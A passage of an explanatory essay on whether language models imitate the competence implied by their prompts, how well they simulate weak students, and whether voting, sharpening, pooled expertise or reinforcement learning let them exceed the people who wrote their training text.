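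Expert personas did improve performance on writing, information extraction, and other tasks where format and tone matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. In models trained on records of step-by-step reasoning, personas improved reasoning and coding regardless of which expert they described, so the extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the claimed expertise.

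The argument from games to text does not strictly require expert personas to work. In ordinary text, experts seldom begin by saying they are experts, so such a statement may be poor evidence of competence. A model trained to be helpful may also already answer as well as it can, so an expert persona would add little. There should be much more room to make such a model perform worse.

### Asking a capable model to be a weak student

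Teachers and designers of tutoring software want models that make the mistakes real students make. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "competence paradox" in asking a broadly capable model to act as someone with only partial knowledge. The model's fluent conversation can hide unrealistic mistakes.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) put language models and pupils on one scale of ability. They used 489 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They estimated each question's difficulty from the assessment's data on how many pupils answered it correctly, then applied the Rasch model to the answers of 11 language models. A model at the 50th percentile would match the average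 pupil.

Several of the strongest models missed the average pupil's level in mathematics by 33 to 41 percentile points on average when they were not told to act as a pupil. Some weaker models came closer, but only because they were worse at mathematics. The researchers then told the models to answer like an average pupil in a particular grade. Their most detailed prompt told the model to decide whether such a pupil would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most plausible wrong answer. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

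The request itself may cause part of the problem, because a model that always gives an average pupil's most likely answer can outscore the pupils. In the same way, an imitator that always plays the most likely move can outplay the players it learned from.

#### Using a student's earlier work

In the studies where the prompt describes a student, it states the student's level in words. Duan and colleagues also gave models a student's earlier programs, which is closer to the original argument. One dataset contained 10,834 Java submissions from 246 students. The models had to predict a student's first attempt at the next exercise, including its errors.

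They scored how well the errors matched by dividing the number of errors found in both programs by the number found in either. If the student makes errors A and B and the model makes B and C, the score is one third.

| Method | Error match |
| --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter model, shown five earlier programs | 0.021 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, shown five earlier programs | 0.081 |
| Model trained on students' programs | 0.115 |

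All the scores are low, although the larger model did better than the smaller one. Duan and colleagues report that a recent model often still wrote correct programs even after it was trained on real student code. This is surprising because the training teaches the model to predict the students' code, and it suggests that the model's earlier training still had a strong influence.

The table doesn't show how close these methods came to the best possible prediction. Students' mistakes may be partly random, as the moves of weak chess players are. Another language model identified the errors, and it agreed with human judges somewhat less than the judges agreed with one another. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to recognise a weak student.

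In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real mathematics tutoring conversations. Prompted models imitated the students poorly. Models trained on the students' replies did much better, but their performance was still limited.

More selective control is sometimes possible. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave models a list of the mathematical skills a simulated student had kept and forgotten. They scored the models on answering questions correctly when they tested kept skills and incorrectly when they tested forgotten ones. If the student had forgotten half the skills, a model that ignored the list and answered everything correctly would score 50%. Prompts could produce the intended mixture of strengths and weaknesses, but how well this worked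 depended on the model.

### Simulated people who know too much

Models can also give answers that are too accurate when they aren't asked to imitate a student. Aher and colleagues (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had models predict how people with various names would answer general-knowledge questions. According to the prompt, the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. For five of the questions, an earlier study provided answers from real people.

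The table gives the median answer, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets. Davinci was a base model, while GPT-4 had received further training.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | Davinci | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
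| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

At least half of GPT-4's simulated people gave exactly the same answer to each question, and that answer was nearly always correct. Aher and colleagues call this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". It was stronger in models that were larger or had more training to follow instructions. The researchers suspected that the instruction training caused the distortion. Comparisons between versions of OpenAI's models were consistent with this, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to confirm it.

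Davinci's scattered answers look more human. The model may have represented the right answers and predicted that an ordinary person would not know them, or it may not have represented them at all. Its median for the number of keys on a piano, for example, was 61 instead of 88. One could test which explanation is right by having davinci complete the same fact in an encyclopedia article. If it wrote 88 there, it would be adjusting its answer to the author. If it was wrong there too, its human-looking errors would come from lacking the fact.

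Detailed information about a person doesn't necessarily remove the distortion. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations built from extensive data on real people, including their answers to cognitive tests. The simulations still chose correct or rational answers more often than the people did.

These results count against the claim that inferred competence governs what a model writes, at least for models with further training. Such models can have plenty of evidence that a person knows little and still answer like someone who knows a lot. But the results do not show that the models fail to infer the person's competence. A model could represent it accurately and still answer correctly because developers have heavily rewarded correct answers.

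### Imitation, confusion or inability

The argument matters for measuring what models can do. If a base model writes poor code after a poor prompt, the score may reflect the programmer it is imitating instead of the best code it could write. The opposing view is that the model simply can't do better, or that the prompt has confused it. Different tests would favour different explanations:

| Test | Imitating a weak author | Confused by the prompt | Unable to do better |
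| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the prompt skilfully without adding information | Results improve | Results may improve | Little change |
| Make a skilled prompt unusual in other ways | Little change | Results get worse | Little change |
| Compare the errors with those of weak authors | Errors match closely | No special match | No special match |

No single test is decisive. A model's errors could match those of weak students without any imitation if the same problems are hard for both. Apartsin and colleagues note that 50% accuracy on a skill the student has supposedly forgotten could mean that the prompt has suppressed the skill, that the questions are hard for the model, or that a faulty method sometimes gives the right answer. They therefore compare each result with the same model's performance when simulating a perfect student.

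Chen and colleagues propose a practical standard for hidden abilities. A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt, a small amount of further training or a change to its internal workings brings out the ability without adding it, or if the model can do another task that requires the same ability. ChatGPT-3.5 meets this standard for playing legal chess moves, since a different prompt was enough to bring out the ability. The results of further training are harder to interpret, because even a small amount might teach the model something new.

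By this standard, Codex could write better code than it wrote after buggy examples, because it wrote better code after correct ones. Chen and colleagues also argued that Codex could distinguish users who wanted buggy code from users who didn't. Their argument relied on the untested assumption that a little training would enable Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

A low score from one prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the best a model can do, whichever explanation is correct. Evaluators can try several prompts, include examples of good work and check whether a little further training produces a large improvement. If none of these helps, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability, but an untried prompt might still reveal it.

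A direct test of the argument would repeat the Codex experiment on a current base model and on a version of it trained to be helpful, giving both the same correct, clumsy and buggy examples. If the base model imitates careless programmers and further training stops this, the buggy examples should harm the base model's code much more than the trained version's. If they harm both equally, confusion or the copying of particular bugs would be a better explanation.

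## Whether a text model can exceed the people who wrote its training text

Good prompts can bring out the best work a model is capable of, but that work might still be no better than what the authors of its training text could do. Whether a model exceeds those authors depends partly on the comparison. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. He uses numerical answers and measures the squared error, averaged over many questions. A model reaches each grade if its error is no larger than the following:

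- weak: the average of the individual people's errors
- medium: the error of the people's averaged answer
- strong: the error of the best single person
- super-strong: the error that remains if the person closest to the truth answers each question

Suppose Dora, Emil and Frida each answer two questions. Dora is 3 too high on both, Emil is 6 too high on the first and right on the second, and Frida is 6 too low on both. The table gives the error a model would have to match, and shows what happens if Frida is 6 too high instead.

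| Grade | Frida too low | Frida too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 21 | 21 |
| Medium | 1 | 17 |
| Strong | 9 | 9 |
| Super-strong | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Cunningham notes that either the medium or the strong grade can be the harder one. The averaged answer is excellent when people's errors cancel and poor when they err in the same direction. In chess, outscoring the best demonstrator corresponds to the strong grade.

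Cunningham argues that a model can reach the first three grades by removing noise and combining expertise, but that the super-strong grade requires something more. In the first column of the table, however, the averaged answer is off by only 1 on each question, which gives a smaller error than taking the closest person's answer each time. So averaging alone can sometimes reach the super-strong grade when answers are numerical. It can't when people choose among fixed options, because a vote can only return an option that somebody chose.

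### Removing scattered errors

Zhang and colleagues, whose chess networks outplayed their demonstrators at low temperatures, also found that lower temperatures improved language models' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. They tested several models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each answer on whether it matched the reference answer exactly, how much its words overlapped with the reference, and whether another language model judged the two equivalent.

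This suggests that sampling adds errors to a text model's answers, as it does to a chess imitator's moves. But the experiment compares each model only with itself at other temperatures, so it doesn't show that any model exceeded the people it learned from. SQuAD is also a poor test for the highest grade. Cunningham points out that people's understanding of a text defines what it means, so a model can't beat all of them at reading comprehension.

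Lowering the temperature isn't quite the same as taking a vote, either. ChessFormer applied temperature to single characters instead of whole moves, and a language model applies it to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference matters more when a model reasons before it answers, because many solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model can produce five solutions to a problem, each with an opening step and a continuation.

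| Opening step | Solution | Probability | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 34% | 12 |
| B | 2 | 22% | 18 |
| B | 3 | 20% | 24 |
| C | 4 | 12% | 24 |
| C | 5 | 12% | 24 |

At a temperature near 0, the model picks the most likely opening, B (42%), then the more likely continuation of B, and answers 18. The most likely complete solution is the first one, which gives 12. The most likely answer is 24, with a total probability of 44%, although no single solution that reaches it has more than 20%.

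#### Voting and sharpening

A developer can find the most likely answer by sampling many solutions and choosing the final answer that comes up most often. This method, called self-consistency, is closer to a real majority vote than sampling at a low temperature. With enough samples, it returns 24 in the example.

Finding the likeliest complete solution requires a different method. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescale the results:

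new probability of x = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α, summed over all possible responses y.

They prove that this differs from sampling each token at a temperature of 1/α. A low temperature favours an opening that has many mediocre continuations, while sharpening whole responses favours an opening that leads to one very probable response. With α = 4, the example gives these probabilities:

| Final answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature of 0.25 at each step | Whole solutions sharpened |
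| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 34% | 28% | 75% |
| 18 | 22% | 39% | 13% |
| 24 | 44% | 33% | 11% |

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program drafts a block of text, picks a random point in the response so far, rewrites everything after that point, and tends to keep whichever version the model assigns a higher probability. After ten rewriting attempts, it drafts the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

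A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 49.6% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with Karan and Du's sharpening method. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solved 78.5%. Sharpening therefore achieved most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone achieved about three-quarters of sharpening's gain.

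In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the sharpened distribution itself explains such gains. They found that existing methods don't come close to sampling from it with a realistic amount of computing. A much simpler method, which periodically keeps the most probable partial responses and discards the rest, largely reproduced the improvement. When they trained a model to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully, the gains were erratic and depended on the model and the task. The gains seem to come from finding responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

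Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined sharpening with voting on three models and three benchmarks, using eight samples per vote. Compared with voting over ordinary samples, accuracy fell in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The example with five solutions shows how this can happen. If 24 is correct, a vote over ordinary samples finds it, but a vote over sharpened samples almost always returns 12.

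Yang and colleagues found that the vote can get worse even when correct solutions become more probable. If sharpening raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 45% but raises that of one wrong answer from 30% to 50%, a single sample becomes more likely to be right, but a large vote will almost certainly pick the wrong answer. Their gentler version of sharpening, which limits how much probability the most probable solutions gain, reversed these losses.

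#### How much a vote can achieve

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) compares votes among 16 sampled answers with an ideal judge who picks a correct answer whenever there is one. On 8,099 multiple-choice questions, the majority vote was about six percentage points less accurate than this judge. A method that gives some answers more influence than others recovered 2.2 of those points. No method that only chooses among the 16 answers can be more accurate than the ideal judge, which corresponds to the super-strong grade, with sampled answers in place of people.

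Even the strong grade is hard to reach when the voters differ in ability. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested groups of three language models and found that a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of groups. That comparison favours the best member because the researchers chose it using the same questions. When they chose it using other questions, the vote beat it in 19% of groups.

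In a majority vote, weak members can outvote a strong one. If one member is right 90% of the time, the other two 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Authors differ in accuracy at least this much on most subjects. A model that gave every author an equal vote on medicine would probably be more accurate than the average author but not more accurate than a good doctor.

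### Learning from writers who know different things

However, doctors write more about medicine than most people do. Cunningham calls this route specialization. But on some subjects, such as astrology and conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two sources, a and b, to produce an imitator better than either. For each question x, let r(a, x) be the chance that source a answers correctly, and let g(a, x) be the share of the text on x that comes from a. The imitator can exceed both sources only if

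the average over x of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a, x) − g(b, x)] is greater than 0.

For an imitator that samples from pooled text to outscore the people who wrote it, those who know more about a question must tend to write more about it. Suppose a test has equal numbers of legal and medical questions. A lawyer answers 90% of the legal questions and 30% of the medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If they write equally about both fields, it scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%.

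When two people each write mostly in their own field, the imitator exceeds both of them even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it gives every demonstrator equal weight on every question.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the doctor answers only 20% of the legal questions correctly, while the lawyer also answers 80% of the medical ones correctly, which raises the lawyer's average to 85%. The better source still writes more in each field, so the condition holds. But the imitator scores 76% on law and 88% on medicine, for an average of 82%, which is below the lawyer's.

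#### An invented world

To test such conditions, Abreu and colleagues needed text by authors whose knowledge they could control. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept its structure but had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting network has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a fictional person died. No language model could have learned these facts from its previous training.

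Each simulated writer has its own copy of the network, in which some facts are wrong. To corrupt a fact, Abreu and colleagues swap one entity for another of the same type, so a wrong place of death is still a place. The writers produce paragraphs about entities, with one simple sentence per fact. The researchers train GPT-2 on these paragraphs and ask it to finish sentences about the true network.

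In the first experiment, each writer's errors were independent of the others'. When 100 writers each had 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single writer's.

The number of writers matters because a vote needs some agreement. With five such writers, at least two have a given fact right only 26% of the time. With 100, about 20 have it right on average, and the other 80 give wrong answers that mostly differ from one another.

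The second experiment gave each writer areas of expertise. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and let the writers' accuracy vary from cluster to cluster. A writer who was right about a share s of a cluster mentioned a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α).

At α = 1, writers mention facts in proportion to their accuracy, and at α = 0 they mention everything. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1. Even when each writer got only 1% or 10% of the facts right, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

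A small departure from this discipline can make the model wrong when ignorant writers share a misconception. Suppose one writer in ten has a fact right and the other nine believe the same falsehood. At α = 1, only the truth appears in the text. At α = 0.9, the falsehood appears 0.9 times for every true statement, so a model that chooses the more likely answer is still right. At α = 0.8, the falsehood appears 1.8 times for every true statement, and the model repeats it.

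#### Questions that no writer could answer

Selecting the right expert can't help with a question that no expert can answer. Cunningham uses simple arithmetic to show how a model might still answer it by combining what different people know. Suppose one person learns that x + y + z = 10 and x − y + z = 4, and so can work out that y = 3. Another learns that x + y + z = 10 and x + y − z = 6, and so can work out that z = 2. Neither person can calculate x − y − z, but a model that learns from both people's records can, since x must be 5, which makes the answer 0.

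Abreu and colleagues used questions that join two facts to test whether a language model makes such combinations. One such question might ask which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, where one fact identifies the screenwriter and another identifies the award. Each simulated writer knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The researchers chose test questions whose two facts belonged to different clusters, so no single writer could answer them.

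They used a larger model than before, with one billion parameters, and trained it on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same cluster. After training, the model completed nearly all single facts correctly but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind, such as the most common award, would have scored 20%.

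The model therefore sometimes combined facts that no writer had combined, but it usually failed to. Rephrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%, while rephrasing the joined facts made no difference. When the model was made to write down the intermediate step, such as the screenwriter's name, before the final answer, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns one question that nobody could answer into two questions that different writers could.

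They also explain why a model might learn to combine facts. A model could memorise the 80,000 joined facts separately, or it could store the 54,500 single facts and a general procedure for joining them. The second solution is more compact as long as the procedure is simple. If training favours compact solutions, the model should learn the procedure and apply it to new pairs.

The results only partly fit this explanation. It predicts a switch to the general procedure once there are enough joined examples, but accuracy on the test questions rose steadily as the researchers added more. The final score of 34% also suggests that the model learned something less general than the procedure in the theory.

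In terms of Cunningham's grades, even 34% is above what the best writer on each question could score without guessing. But exceeding the writers is easier in the invented world than it would be in reality. Every fact has a short, definite answer, and the writers in the last experiment never state falsehoods. The test also specifies which facts to join, whereas in research much of the difficulty is noticing that two facts belong together.

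Real authors also read one another. Working together, a lawyer and a cryptographer may easily answer a question that neither could answer alone, so a model that exceeds every individual doesn't necessarily exceed what people can do by cooperating. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting people and being one of them

So far, every answer has come from what the writers of the text knew. But text also records events that its writers only observed, and a model can learn from those too. Cunningham imagines a model trained on many astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. If asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date, it should use the cycle, because that gives the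 best prediction. In 2023 he knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues more broadly that predicting text can be harder than writing it. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write the line "3127, 53, 59" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. But to predict the second number from the first, a model has to factor 3127, which is harder. If the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

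Yudkowsky gives several less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and predicting it may require understanding the phenomenon better than the scientists did. An author may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A person can make a mistake without any effort, but predicting that exact mistake requires understanding how the person thinks. Yudkowsky compares someone who predicts such mistakes to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

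Training a model only to predict text doesn't limit it to the capability of the people who wrote that text. The loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even if the model is already as capable as the writers. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same reasoning to argue that a model isn't limited to the capability of even the smartest writers.

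Yudkowsky also concludes that the models' task is harder than being a human, and this drew more objections. One reply to his LessWrong post points out that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input. Perfectly predicting the signals from a person's retina would be just as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, yet nobody concludes that people have unlimited abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the same theory of the brain, which neuroscientists call predictive coding.

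If that objection is right, the difficulty of the task is a poor guide to how capable a model will become, which depends more on its data, its design and the available computation. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea of a ceiling, and his critic agreed that there isn't one.

Another critic in the same discussion saw no reason to think that current designs could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. Training does reward learning to factor, but only slightly. A model that can't factor loses at most about 13 bits when it has to guess a five-digit prime. If such a number accounts for one prediction in a million, learning to factor would lower the average loss by at most about 0.000013 bits. A network of limited size can lower its loss more by learning other things first.

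A third objection is that text models face the same feedback loop as chess imitators. If a model analyzing a chess game wrongly writes that a player has captured the queen, it will treat the capture as real and may soon propose nonsensical moves. Small errors could accumulate this way until the text no longer resembles anything people wrote. Another participant proposed testing this theory by having a model play several games in a row, since its play should get steadily worse if the theory is right.

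Even a model that predicted better than any person might not show it when asked a question. People who see 3127 in a conversation will often say it looks prime, so an accurate imitator may predict that reply even if it can factor the number. Similarly, Maia-2 played badly at low ratings despite computing better moves. Pure imitation can give an answer beyond human ability only in a context where the right answer is also the likely continuation, such as Cunningham's astronomical record.

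Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because they were describing what a vote among demonstrators can establish and he was describing what training rewards. His argument removes a supposed barrier to superhuman ability, but it doesn't include an example of a model that became superhuman by imitation.

### Training beyond imitation

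AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and no author of their training text had published a solution. These results don't settle whether imitators can reach the super-strong grade, because developers no longer train their strongest mathematical models by imitation alone. According to one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post, training beyond imitation had already made the question of what a pure text predictor could do "academic" by 2024.

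A model can learn from people's ratings as well as by imitating their writing. Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one, and Cunningham counts this as tacit knowledge that a model can use. He cites an experiment in which a model that learned from people's judgments of summaries wrote summaries that readers preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, since the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters valued.

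For mathematics, developers can reward a model using a program that checks its answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with such rewards as a standard way to turn a language model into a strong mathematical reasoner. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that reached a correct answer more likely. The program can reward a solution that no person would have written.

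This team, which did not build the chess networks, measured what reinforcement learning adds. They tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On an average attempt, the model solved 10.0% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. Karan and Du's sharpening method, applied to the original model, did no better than always choosing the most likely token. So reinforcement learning had done more than sharpen the original model's probabilities, at least on these harder problems.

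Even so, the two models agreed on most of each solution. In another test, the original model wrote the text, but the researchers substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised the rate to 13.2%. One early choice can change everything that follows, so the small number of substitutions doesn't mean that reinforcement learning had a small effect.

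Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the original models solve as many problems as the further-trained ones when both get a large number of attempts at each problem. In those cases, the models could already produce correct solutions after learning by imitation, and the further training made them do so more often. But a correct solution among hundreds of wrong ones is useful only to someone who can recognise it, which on an open problem requires a reliable way to check proofs.

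The models in this experiment have at most 8 billion parameters, and people had already solved all the problems. The results therefore can't show how much of the 2026 mathematics came from imitation and how much from training on checked answers.
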